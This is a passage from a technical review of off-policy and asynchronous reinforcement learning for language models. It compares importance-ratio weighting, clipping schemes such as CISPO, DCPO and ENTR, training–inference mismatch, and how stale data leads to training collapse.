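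They also tested length normalisation inside VESPO. Dividing $\log W$ by $T$ made training collapse around step 350, and dividing by $\sqrt T$ caused repeated spikes in the gradient. Without normalisation, training was stable. They conclude that normalisation lets long answers dominate the gradient and pushes the model towards ever longer ones.

The collapse may instead have happened because dividing by $T$ removes VESPO's main protection against large updates. After the division, almost every ratio is close to 1, so VESPO's function gives almost every answer full weight, and VESPO has no separate hard limit. The test therefore can't show whether the length bias or the missing protection caused the collapse.

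### The case for dropping the ratio

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that training can often do without the correction. GRPO multiplies the gradient by the ratio to correct for old data, and also uses the ratio to determine when clipping stops an update. The researchers removed each of these uses separately while training a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch.

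Removing the correction barely affected stability and made learning only slightly worse, whereas removing the clipping made training unstable. They found that the correction was also unnecessary in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO stayed stable even without clipping during the 300 steps they tested. They attribute this stability to its smaller updates.

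Ratio-based clipping also fails when the trainer makes only one update per batch. The old and new models are then identical when the trainer computes the ratio, so the ratio is always 1 and nothing is clipped. In a test under these conditions, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed.

Their alternative, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), needs only the current model's probabilities. It ignores an answer if its average log-probability per token is above a threshold:

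$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})>\tau$$

With $\tau=-0.15$, this means answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 86%. The reasoning is that a given change to an already very likely choice alters the policy more than the same change to a moderately likely one. LGPO remained stable with one update per batch and took about 18% less training time than standard GRPO. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 26.0% with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0% and 33.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

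Because LGPO averages over tokens, its threshold doesn't automatically tighten as answers get longer. But these experiments used small models and only two to four updates per batch, so they provide little evidence about long answers that span many updates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing the correction biases the gradient, but claim that the extra bias did no visible harm to stability in the settings they tested.

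### The same problem with no stale data

Answers can need importance weighting even if the model hasn't changed since writing them. Most systems use one program, the inference engine, to write answers quickly and another to calculate updates. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the two programs use different low-level routines and number formats. Computers round numbers as they add them, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token through different subnetworks and change its probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

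As in the worked example, even at zero staleness, if the two engines' log-probabilities differed independently by 0.02 per token, a band from 0.5 to 2 would keep 70% of 1,000-token answers but 10% of 16,000-token answers.

The ratio can reveal and correct for the mismatch between the engines only if it uses probabilities from the engine that generated the answer. The standard GRPO recipe that Zhang, Kim and colleagues describe instead recalculates the old model's probabilities with the training engine. That ratio measures only what the updates have changed, so it is 1 before the first update however much the engines disagree.

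Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem after four runs collapsed while training a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools. Some of these runs made only one update per batch. The usual fixes didn't help, so they suspected the gap between the engines. They have since revised their account and limited its claims to the runs that support them.

The gap between the training and inference engines can change during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that it depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates can suppress it, so it isn't just constant rounding noise. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should aim to improve the model as the inference engine runs it, because an update that improves only the training engine's version may not help the version that generates the answers.

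Weighting can help with this mismatch too. In a test by Shen and colleagues, GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.60. It rose higher when they capped the ratios between the engines or made the training engine reuse the original choice of subnetworks. VESPO alone matched GRPO with reused subnetworks, and VESPO with reused subnetworks reached the highest reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues instead discard an entire answer if the two models disagree too much at any single token. The threshold is the same for every length, but a longer answer has more chances to exceed it. If each token independently has a probability $p$ of doing so, the chance of keeping the answer is

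$$(1-p)^T\approx e^{-pT}$$

If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing its answer to be rejected, the trainer would keep 90% of 1,000-token answers but only 20% of 16,000-token ones. They acknowledge that this "systematically penalizes long reasoning chains". Judging answers by their average disagreement instead largely removes the dependence on length, though it can miss a single severe error. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, either rule alone stabilised training when its threshold was strict enough. With looser thresholds, training was stable only when the two rules were combined.

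## Which words stop being reinforced when old samples are reused?

Even when an old answer is used for training, some of its tokens can be left out of the update. PPO and GRPO apply clipping to each token separately, and this mostly removes tokens that the model seldom chooses. These often include words that begin a second look at a problem, such as "wait" and "however". Clipping could therefore make the model less likely to reconsider its reasoning, even if long and short answers reach the trainer equally often.

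### How clipping treats one token

Let $\rho_t$ be a token's importance ratio and $\hat A$ the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The token adds $M_t\,\rho_t\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$ to the update, where

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \hat A>0\ \text{and}\ \rho_t>1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \hat A<0\ \text{and}\ \rho_t<1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

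With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the trainer stops reinforcing a token in a rewarded answer once the token's probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops suppressing a token in a penalised answer once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. It always uses a token whose probability has moved the other way, such as one that has become less likely although its answer was rewarded.

Clipping has no effect on fresh data until the second update on a batch, but it can start sooner in an asynchronous system. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this depends on which weights the trainer measures the ratio from. If it uses the weights that generated the answer, drift during the delay counts towards the clipping limits. If it uses its own weights from just before the batch, only changes within the batch count,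 however old the answer is.

When the delay does count, heavy drift removes more penalties than rewards. If the log-ratios follow the normal distribution from the previous section, but with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.02, 27% of ratios are above 1.2 and 47% are below 0.8. With more drift, the share below 0.8 keeps growing, but the share above 1.2 can't rise any further, because the ratios must average 1 and a few very large ones are balanced by many small ones.

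### Why rare words reach the limit first

A token whose probability rises from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2, while one that rises from 90% to 91% has a ratio of only 1.01. The same training signal also changes a rare token's probability by a larger factor. A language model gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The last column below shows the ratio after one token's score rises by 0.2 and the other scores stay the same.

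| Old probability | Reinforcement stops above | Suppression stops below | Ratio after the same small push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 1.10 |
| 90% | never | 72% | 1.02 |

Only the 1% token has passed the upper limit. The gap is wider in practice because a rewarded update raises a 1% token's score about ten times as much as a 90% token's.

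Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *DCPO* that a token whose probability starts above 83% can't reach a ratio of 1.2. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 90% after some 60 updates. The upper limit therefore affects only a small share of tokens, but these are the ones where the model is still choosing between alternatives.

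The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% with one whose probability falls from 99% to 80%. The first token's ratio is 100, far outside the limits, even though its probability changed by only about one percentage point. The second token's probability fell by 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still within the limits.

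Clipping slows the growth of a rare word but doesn't prevent it, because each new batch resets the limits around the word's new probability. A word that rose exactly to the upper limit with every batch would need 13 batches to grow from 1% to 10%, or 10 batches with DAPO's higher limit of 1.28.

### What MiniMax saw

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes an earlier reasoning model from the developers of MiniMax-M2. When they applied GRPO directly to a base model, long reasoning did not emerge, and they used controlled comparisons to identify clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model, and the ratio of their new probability to their old one rose quickly. Clipping therefore excluded them after the first update, so they stopped contributing to the later updates in a batch that was used for 16 rounds. Raising the upper clipping limit,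 as DAPO does, helped less in this setup.

Their alternative, CISPO, caps the weight of a token instead of removing the token:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $i$ indexes the answers in a group, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means the trainer treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. If "Wait" has doubled in probability in a rewarded answer, exact token weighting would give it a weight of 2, GRPO gives it 0, and CISPO with a cap of 1.2 would give it 1.2. Like the capped weights in the previous section, CISPO's cap biases the update slightly but keeps some signal from every token.

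The developers compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B, which has a conventional architecture. On AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of updates, and it matched DAPO's accuracy with half as many updates. CISPO also used DAPO's length penalty and its rule for discarding uniform groups, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of clipping better than the comparison with GRPO does.

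MiniMax's explanation combines three claims that each need their own evidence: reflective words lose their reinforcement, the model then reflects less, and it then reasons worse.

### Reflective words among the clipped tokens

Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and listed the 50 tokens that clipping removed most often at update 50, with one list for rewarded answers and another for penalised answers. "Wait" is on both lists, "However" only on the penalised list, and "Instead" only on the rewarded list. Most of the other entries are digits, mathematical symbols and ordinary words such as "the".

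This confirms, in a model unrelated to MiniMax's, that reflective words lose gradient. But the lists rank tokens by how often clipping removed them, so "the" may rank high simply because it is common. The lists don't show whether clipping removes "Wait" more often than other equally rare words.

Clipping also stops the trainer from further suppressing "Wait" when it appears in a wrong answer. If reflective words appear mostly in wrong answers, as can happen when a model reflects mainly on hard problems, clipping may prevent more suppression of these words than reinforcement.

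In agents, the clipped tokens can instead be formatting symbols. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) examines a failed run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was learning to use a search tool. Most of the clipped tokens in the paper's examples were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets that mark a search request. Soon afterwards the model began to break the required format, its searches failed, and training collapsed. The examples come from a few updates just before the collapse, so healthy runs might look different.

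Li, Elmahdy and colleagues treat clipping as a sign that the data no longer fit the model. They calculate the gradient that clipping removes from a batch and divide the whole update by the size of that gradient, so the model takes a smaller step when that gradient is larger. This kept training stable in their search tests and in mathematics runs on AReaL, the asynchronous system described earlier.

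### Whether the model then reflects less

The evidence for this claim is weaker. MiniMax's developers saw long reasoning fail to emerge and traced the failure to clipping, but at the time their model's training and inference engines also computed slightly different probabilities, which kept reward from growing until the developers corrected the mismatch. Their comparison on Qwen2.5-32B avoids that problem, but it measures accuracy, not how often each model reconsiders its work.

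Wu and colleagues found in their work on trimming answers that reflective words can also spread under GRPO, even on easy problems. Clipping therefore doesn't always prevent these words from spreading, though it may do so when the trainer reuses each batch as heavily as MiniMax did.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would exempt reflective words from clipping in one run and equally rare non-reflective words in another, then count how often each model checks its work.

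### Whether looser limits improve reasoning

Qi and colleagues came closest to testing MiniMax's explanation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 10%. Training reward then rose substantially faster. They also removed each limit separately.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Upper only, so reinforcement continues | Kept choices varied, but little gain in speed |
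| Lower only, so suppression continues | Much faster at first, then reward fell as choices lost their variety |
| Both | Fast and stable |

In this experiment, letting the model keep suppressing rare tokens in wrong answers sped up learning more than removing the upper limit did. Removing the limit alone was not enough, which suggests that lost reinforcement was not the main problem. The limit may matter more with 16 rounds of updates per batch, because rewarded tokens have more chances to reach it.

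CISPO has done badly in other studies. It collapsed in some runs by Qi and colleagues, including one on 1,460 problems that the starting model was known to be able to solve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ARLArena* on agents that handle simulated household chores, online shopping, puzzles and mathematics. CISPO improved quickly at first, but training on the household tasks broke down around update 130. Its average score across all tasks was 34.0, compared with 46.2 for GRPO.

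Both groups traced the trouble to penalised tokens. Qi and colleagues started from an unstable method that used every token, then blocked updates only on penalised tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 50 percentage points. This stabilised training, although it blocked at most 0.5% of updates. These tokens must have started with a probability of at least 50%, so the blocked updates were not reinforcing rare words.

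Wang, Zhang and colleagues excluded from training whole penalised answers that had become much less likely under the new model. On the household tasks, this raised CISPO's success rate from 54.4% to 78.9%, compared with 62.4% for GRPO. The change didn't alter how CISPO treats rewarded tokens, so that treatment probably didn't cause the collapse.

DCPO, the method by Yang, Dou and colleagues, keeps clipping but gives rare tokens more room. If $q$ is a token's old probability, its upper limit is

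$$\rho_t\le\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac{4\,\epsilon_{\text{high}}}{q}}$$

with an overall maximum of 10. With $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$, a 1% token could reach 5% before reinforcement stopped, instead of 1.2%. The lower limit for the same token would be 0.5 instead of 0.8.

DCPO removed about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DCPO scored 38.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 32.1% with GRPO and 31.6% with DAPO. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 7.5% with both DCPO and GRPO. DCPO also changes how the trainer computes advantages and averages over tokens, but in a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the new limits alone outperformed GRPO and DAPO.

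*BAPO* (2025) instead adjusts the clipping limits during training to balance the contributions of rewarded and penalised tokens within the batch. Neither BAPO nor DCPO, whose limits depend on a token's probability, singles out reflective words. Better accuracy from such methods is evidence that clipping discards useful signal, but that signal could just as well come from digits and symbols as from reflective words.

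### Uneven weights inside the limits

Rewarded tokens that aren't clipped are still reinforced unequally, because GRPO multiplies each token's update by its ratio, which is its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token in a rewarded answer whose probability has fallen from 90% to 10%. Its weight is 1/9, so the trainer barely reinforces it, although its probability has the furthest to rise. Tokens whose probability has already risen get weights above 1 until they reach the clipping limit.

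When Wang, Liu and colleagues set all the weights to 1, final accuracy was about the same, but the model's choices stayed varied for longer and its answers became repetitive more slowly. Their method, ASPO, inverts the ratio for rewarded tokens, so the weight of 1/9 becomes 9 before a cap applies. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher with ASPO than with GRPO, at 65.0% versus 61.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 71.8% versus 68.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

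ASPO still removes rewarded tokens above the upper limit, so these gains don't come from restoring the words that MiniMax lost. It also no longer corrects for old data. The new model rarely writes the token in the example, so the usual correction gives it less weight. ASPO gives it more, which pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. That may be harmless with four updates per batch, as in these experiments, but it could hinder learning if the data were many versions old.

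### Limits that follow the model's uncertainty

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied asynchronous training directly in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* and found that ratios vary more where the model is less certain of the next token. Entropy, the measure of this uncertainty, is high when several tokens are about equally likely. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore removes many tokens at these points.

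It also lets through noise where the model is nearly certain. The sampler occasionally draws a very unlikely token there, and a tiny difference between the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to it produces a large ratio. If one engine gives the token a probability of 0.1% and the other 0.2%, the ratio is 2 even though the model hasn't changed.

Their method, ENTR, keeps a token only if

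$$\frac{(\log\rho_t)^2}{H_t+\epsilon}\le\tau$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy when the model wrote the token, $\tau$ sets the strictness, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Four times the entropy allows about twice the deviation in the log-ratio.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ENTR with that of IcePop, which keeps only ratios within a fixed interval, and M2PO, which removes the largest deviations until the batch average is low enough.

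| Method | Seven search benchmarks | BrowseComp-Plus (deep search) | AIME 2024–2026 | GSM8K with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous GRPO | 36.2 | 38.6 | 17.5 | 96.1 |
| Asynchronous GRPO | 30.9 | 28.9 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| IcePop | 32.3 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 65.0 |
| M2PO | 34.1 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 95.3 |
| ENTR | 35.7 | 37.3 | 17.0 | 95.7 |

ENTR recovers most of what asynchronous training loses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues tuned IcePop and ENTR to each remove 0.07% of tokens at the start. By the end, IcePop was removing 19% of tokens, with an average entropy of 3.47, while ENTR was removing 0.12%, with an average entropy of 0.11.

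In tests of ENTR's two parts on BrowseComp-Plus, keeping the uncertain tokens that a fixed limit would reject added 2.6 percentage points, and removing noise at confident points added 2.2. Nearly half the benefit therefore came from removing noise, which has little to do with preserving choices. ENTR also applies ordinary PPO clipping to the tokens it keeps, so a rewarded "Wait" above the upper limit still gets no reinforcement. High entropy doesn't prove that a token marks reflection, since entropy can be just as high at a search term or the next step of a calculation.

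Zhao and colleagues ran two further tests to separate staleness within a rollout from staleness between rollouts. In the first, they let one rollout span up to nine model versions and kept the delay after its last token to one version. In the second, they kept the span at one version and raised the delay to as many as 30. ENTR remained stable in both tests, but reward fell steadily, though more slowly when the staleness was within the rollout.

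They attribute the slower decline to ENTR's tolerance for the jump in uncertainty when new weights take over partway through an answer. The decline could also be slower because lengthening the span ages the average token only about half as much as lengthening the delay by the same amount.

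## How stale can the data be before behaviour breaks down?

ENTR never collapsed, even with a delay of 30 updates, but other runs have collapsed on data only two updates old. The limits vary this much because the damage depends on how much the model has changed since it generated the data, and the number of updates is only a rough measure of that change.

Old data can also harm training in two ways. It can cause a collapse, in which reward and accuracy fall suddenly and don't recover, or a steady bias, which is easier to miss because training continues but settles at a lower level.

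### Runs that collapsed

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. They kept a fixed lag between the version of the model that wrote the answers and the version being trained. Training was stable with no lag, but it collapsed near update 220 with a lag of 8, near update 150 with a lag of 16, and near update 130 with a lag of 32. A lag of 8 would therefore have looked safe in a 200-update trial.

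Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. Its benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of 1. With a lag of 8, the score peaked higher, near 0.34, and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

In the comparison of methods at a lag of 8, plain GRPO collapsed at step 429 and GSPO at step 424. These collapses barely show in the results table, which reports each run's best checkpoint. GRPO's best score on AIME 2024 was 30.2% at a lag of 8, compared with 31.3% at a lag of 1.

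At the same lag, neither GRPO nor GSPO collapsed when the trainer reused the inference engine's choice of subnetworks for each token, so the mismatch between the two engines, and not only lag, must have contributed to the collapses. Yang and colleagues also propose tighter clipping limits for the tenth of tokens whose ratios have moved furthest from 1. With GSPO and the reused subnetworks, the model scored 34.8% at a lag of 8 with these limits, compared with 33.1% without them.

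In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a 7-billion-parameter model collapse on MATH at a lag of ten. They had weighted each answer by its full importance ratio, capped at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking rule they tried. On a mathematics task with up to five tool calls and 12,000 tokens per answer, the same correction failed at a lag of only two. This task may have tolerated less staleness because importance ratios vary more over longer answers, and because the tool calls often contained text unlike the model's usual output.

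### Staleness multiplied by learning rate

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of each update. The usual optimiser rescales gradients, so the distance the model moves in $k$ updates is at most roughly proportional to $k\eta$. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, use this to limit the bias from old data. If $\delta$ is the difference between GRPO's average gradient on old data and on fresh data, then under local smoothness conditions

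$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le C\,k\,\eta$$

where $k$ is the age of the data in updates and $C$ depends on the model and the training setup.

In the experiments, the rollout workers received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag $k$ rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then dropped back to 0. The bound on the average bias therefore grew roughly with $S\eta$, and doubling $S$ while halving $\eta$ leaves it about the same.

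This bound limits the size of the bias but doesn't show that the bias causes a collapse. Song and colleagues propose that a feedback loop does, in which the bias from old data pushes the language model further in the direction it is already moving. If this push is strong enough compared with the noise in the gradient, the drift sustains itself. Their model of the loop gives a threshold at a roughly constant value of $S\eta$, so the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/S$. Their model assumes that the bias reinforces the recent movement and that the direction persists when the workers get new weights, and neither assumption follows from the bound.

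They tested the prediction on MATH with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without extra correction for staleness. The table shows the update at which they recorded a collapse. Both models gave the same results.

| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
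| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. In further runs with the larger model at $S=32$, a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ was stable for about 1,400 updates, which puts the threshold between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. If the same threshold applies at other values of $S$, the highest safe learning rate would be about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ at $S=16$ and $3.2\times10^{-7}$ at $S=8$.

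Training therefore tolerated an interval of 16 updates at one learning rate but broke down at twice that rate. A claim that a method tolerates a staleness of 16 is of little use without the learning rate.

The table also shows that a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in every run that collapsed, except for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with $S=16$, where it was $6.4\times10^{-5}$. A run therefore counts as stable only if it lasts well past the point where this product predicts a collapse. The 1,400-update runs lasted more than twice that long.

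The agreement across each row is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues record a collapse only when the workers receive new weights, so at $S=32$ a recorded time of 32 could mean a failure at any point in the first 32 updates. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more staleness did make the collapse happen earlier, at update 130 instead of update 220. The theory allows for this close to the threshold, where the drift is slower and its speed still depends on staleness.

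The constants don't carry over between setups. *Stale but Stable* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and its GRPO run lasted more than 400 steps. At the same learning rate, the Llama runs collapsed by update 32 and the Qwen run by update 64. The rule is useful for adjusting a setup whose threshold is already known, but a new setup needs its own trial runs.

Lowering the learning rate also offsets some of the time that asynchronous training saves. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates the model needs, allowing more staleness shortens training only if it cuts the time per update by more than half.

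### Warning signs

Huang and colleagues found that a falling effective sample size came before the collapses they studied. For a batch of $B$ answers with importance weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one answer has a weight of 8 and the other seven have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1.2, and that one answer determines nearly the whole update.

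In their MATH run, the effective sample size fell first. Then the gap between the old and new models' probabilities rose sharply, and reward and accuracy dropped. They saw the same order on school mathematics problems and on an arithmetic puzzle.

Their method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when this happens:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{old}}}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the effective sample size divided by the batch size, measured on the current data and on fresh data. If the share falls to a quarter of its fresh-data value, the learning rate halves. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues, since it takes smaller steps when the model has drifted furthest from its data. VCPO also chooses the baseline that makes the weighted gradient least noisy.

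VCPO reached 71.6% on MATH-500 at a lag of ten, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and used 31% fewer processor-hours. On the tool task, at a lag of two, it scored 27.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for synchronous training, and used 60% fewer processor-hours. It was still stable at a lag of 128, but the time savings had levelled off by a lag of ten, so there was little reason to let the data get that old.

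Xu and colleagues instead measured the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In synchronous training it stayed near 0. With a lag of 16, it began to rise around update 80, about 70 updates before the run collapsed. With a lag of 8, it spiked around update 180, about 40 updates before that run collapsed.

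The warning can come much later than this. In the Llama run at $S=32$ with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, close to the stability threshold, the similarity fell to a healthy level and rose again only around the time reward dropped. A low value therefore does not prove that a run is safe. Healthy runs also showed high similarity early on, while reward was rising quickly.

GAC shrinks the part of each gradient that points in the same direction as the previous gradient, and skips the update if the two are too similar. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with a lag of 16 for the two asynchronous methods.

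| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO on old data | GAC on old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| 4 billion | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| 8 billion | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated directions drive the collapse. But removing part of a gradient or skipping an update also reduces how far the model moves. Their main comparison doesn't include GRPO with a lower learning rate, so smaller steps might account for some of the benefit.

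### Stable training on very old data

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid importance ratios altogether. Their method, GGPO, compares the learner policy with a reference model, which is a copy of the learner that the trainer refreshes every 160 updates. Each answer in a group gets an adjusted reward

$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

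where $\beta$ is a small constant. Training tries to make the adjusted rewards in a group equal. A right answer starts with a higher adjusted reward than a wrong one, so the update makes it more likely, and its adjusted reward falls as its probability grows.

The strength of the push on answer $i$ in a group of $m$ is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}-\frac1m$$

With eight answers, this value always lies between −0.125 and 0.875, so no single answer can dominate the batch as one with a huge importance ratio can.

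Zhang and Zhang varied how many updates the trainer made on each collection of answers before the workers wrote a new one. GGPO kept its accuracy as this number rose from 8 to 128, while GRPO and AGRO, a closely related method, became less accurate. The runs lasted 8,000 updates, so early stopping doesn't explain GGPO's stability. The figure of 128 overstates the typical staleness, because the answers are between 0 and 127 updates old when the trainer uses them, or about 64 on average.

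*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's system, which has two separate limits. The workers load only every $j$-th version of the weights, and the trainer rejects answers more than $k$ versions old. The usual setting is $j=16$ and $k=32$. Zhou and colleagues used 1,024 Google TPU processors to train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on programming problems. In under 13 hours, the share of test problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 12.8%.

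A large model can evidently learn a lot under staleness limits this loose. But the gain is measured against the model before training, so it doesn't show how much staleness hurt performance. A short run may also end before a slow drift turns into a collapse.

### Out-of-date estimates of success

Weighting a token doesn't update its advantage, which still reflects how well the old model finished the answer, as it does in CTPO. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "advantage staleness" in *COPC*.

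Suppose the old model succeeded 50% of the time with a short approach and 40% with a long one. The new model would still succeed 50% of the time with the short approach, but 70% with the long one. Both models choose each approach half the time, so the tokens that open each approach have a ratio of 1. The old answers give the short approach an advantage of +0.05 and the long one −0.05, so they push these openings towards the short approach by 0.10. Fresh answers would push them towards the long approach by 0.20.

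The trainer is therefore discouraging the long approach just as the model becomes good at it. The full importance ratio would fix this, but it would add the noise described earlier. The trainer can also make the opposite error, encouraging the long approach when the model has become worse at it.

Algorithms with a critic have the same problem in the baseline. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, from the team behind ENTR, show that a critic trained on old answers learns the old model's chance of success. At a point $s$ in an answer, the resulting error is

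$$b(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

where $V^\pi$ and $V^\mu$ are the new and old models' chances of success from there. In their measurements the gap was largest near the start of an answer, because more of the continuation was still to come. That is also where the model commits itself to an approach.

*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on how much an update can improve the model. It separates the lag that exists when the trainer starts on a batch from the lag that builds up as the trainer makes further updates. If the advantages are those of the old model, the initial lag weakens the bound before training on the batch begins. Using the current model's advantages removes that penalty, but not the penalty for the lag that builds up later.

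V-trace, the correction for games and navigation tasks described earlier, is hard to apply to long answers that earn a reward only at the end. If it covers only a few hundred tokens at a time, it usually doesn't reach the reward. If it covers the rest of the answer, it multiplies thousands of ratios capped at 1. With an average factor of 0.999 per token, the reward's weight would fall to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000. BRACE multiplies at most 100 of these factors and then uses the answer's actual result, so the same average would leave the reward with a weight of at least 0.90, however long the answer was.

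COPC corrects the advantage with a sum over later tokens. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in the critic's estimate when token $j$ is added, with the final reward taking the place of the estimate at the end. In the main experiments, the advantage of token $t$ was

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

where $\bar\rho_j$ is the token's importance ratio, clipped at both ends. Later steps that the new model is more likely to take count for more. Because each change has only one ratio attached, the weights can't grow or vanish with length. COPC separately drops tokens from the model's update if their ratios are too far from 1.

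Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with tools at staleness levels from 8 to 64. All the runs were stable and reached similar accuracy on AIME 2025. On a search task with a 3-billion-parameter model, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. COPC also collapsed when they replaced its corrected advantages with ordinary ones, and its average accuracy was 40.8% instead of 44.6%. The two versions were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that out-of-date advantages can contribute to a collapse.

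BRACE also stayed stable up to a staleness of 50, but its score fell from 0.39 at a staleness of 5 to 0.35 at 10, then settled between 0.29 and 0.31 from 15 to 50. Someone looking only for collapses would miss this steady bias. One possible reason for it is that BRACE corrects only the first 100 tokens after each position, so in a long answer, most of the continuation still reflects how the old model would have finished.

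### What the model does as training fails

The main plots of these collapses show reward, accuracy and optimiser signals such as gradient similarity, effective sample size and the mismatch between old and new probabilities. They show when training failed but not how the answers changed. Reward can fall because the model stops too early, never stops, repeats itself or breaks the format of its tool calls.

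Other runs suggest that behaviour doesn't always break down in the same way. The search agent in the previous section broke its required format first, while answers in *APRIL*'s synchronous runs grew until they reached the length limit. Very old data can't explain the *APRIL* failures, because those runs waited for every rollout to finish.

Steady losses in performance are just as hard to interpret from scores alone. The fall from 0.39 to 0.30 in the BRACE runs could mean that the model learned to give up sooner, or that it worked for just as long but less well. Distinguishing these would require measuring the length of right and wrong answers, the number of tool calls, and the share of attempts that reached a limit, at the same point in training for each level of staleness.

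## How can the effect of a shortcut be told from other causes of longer or shorter answers?

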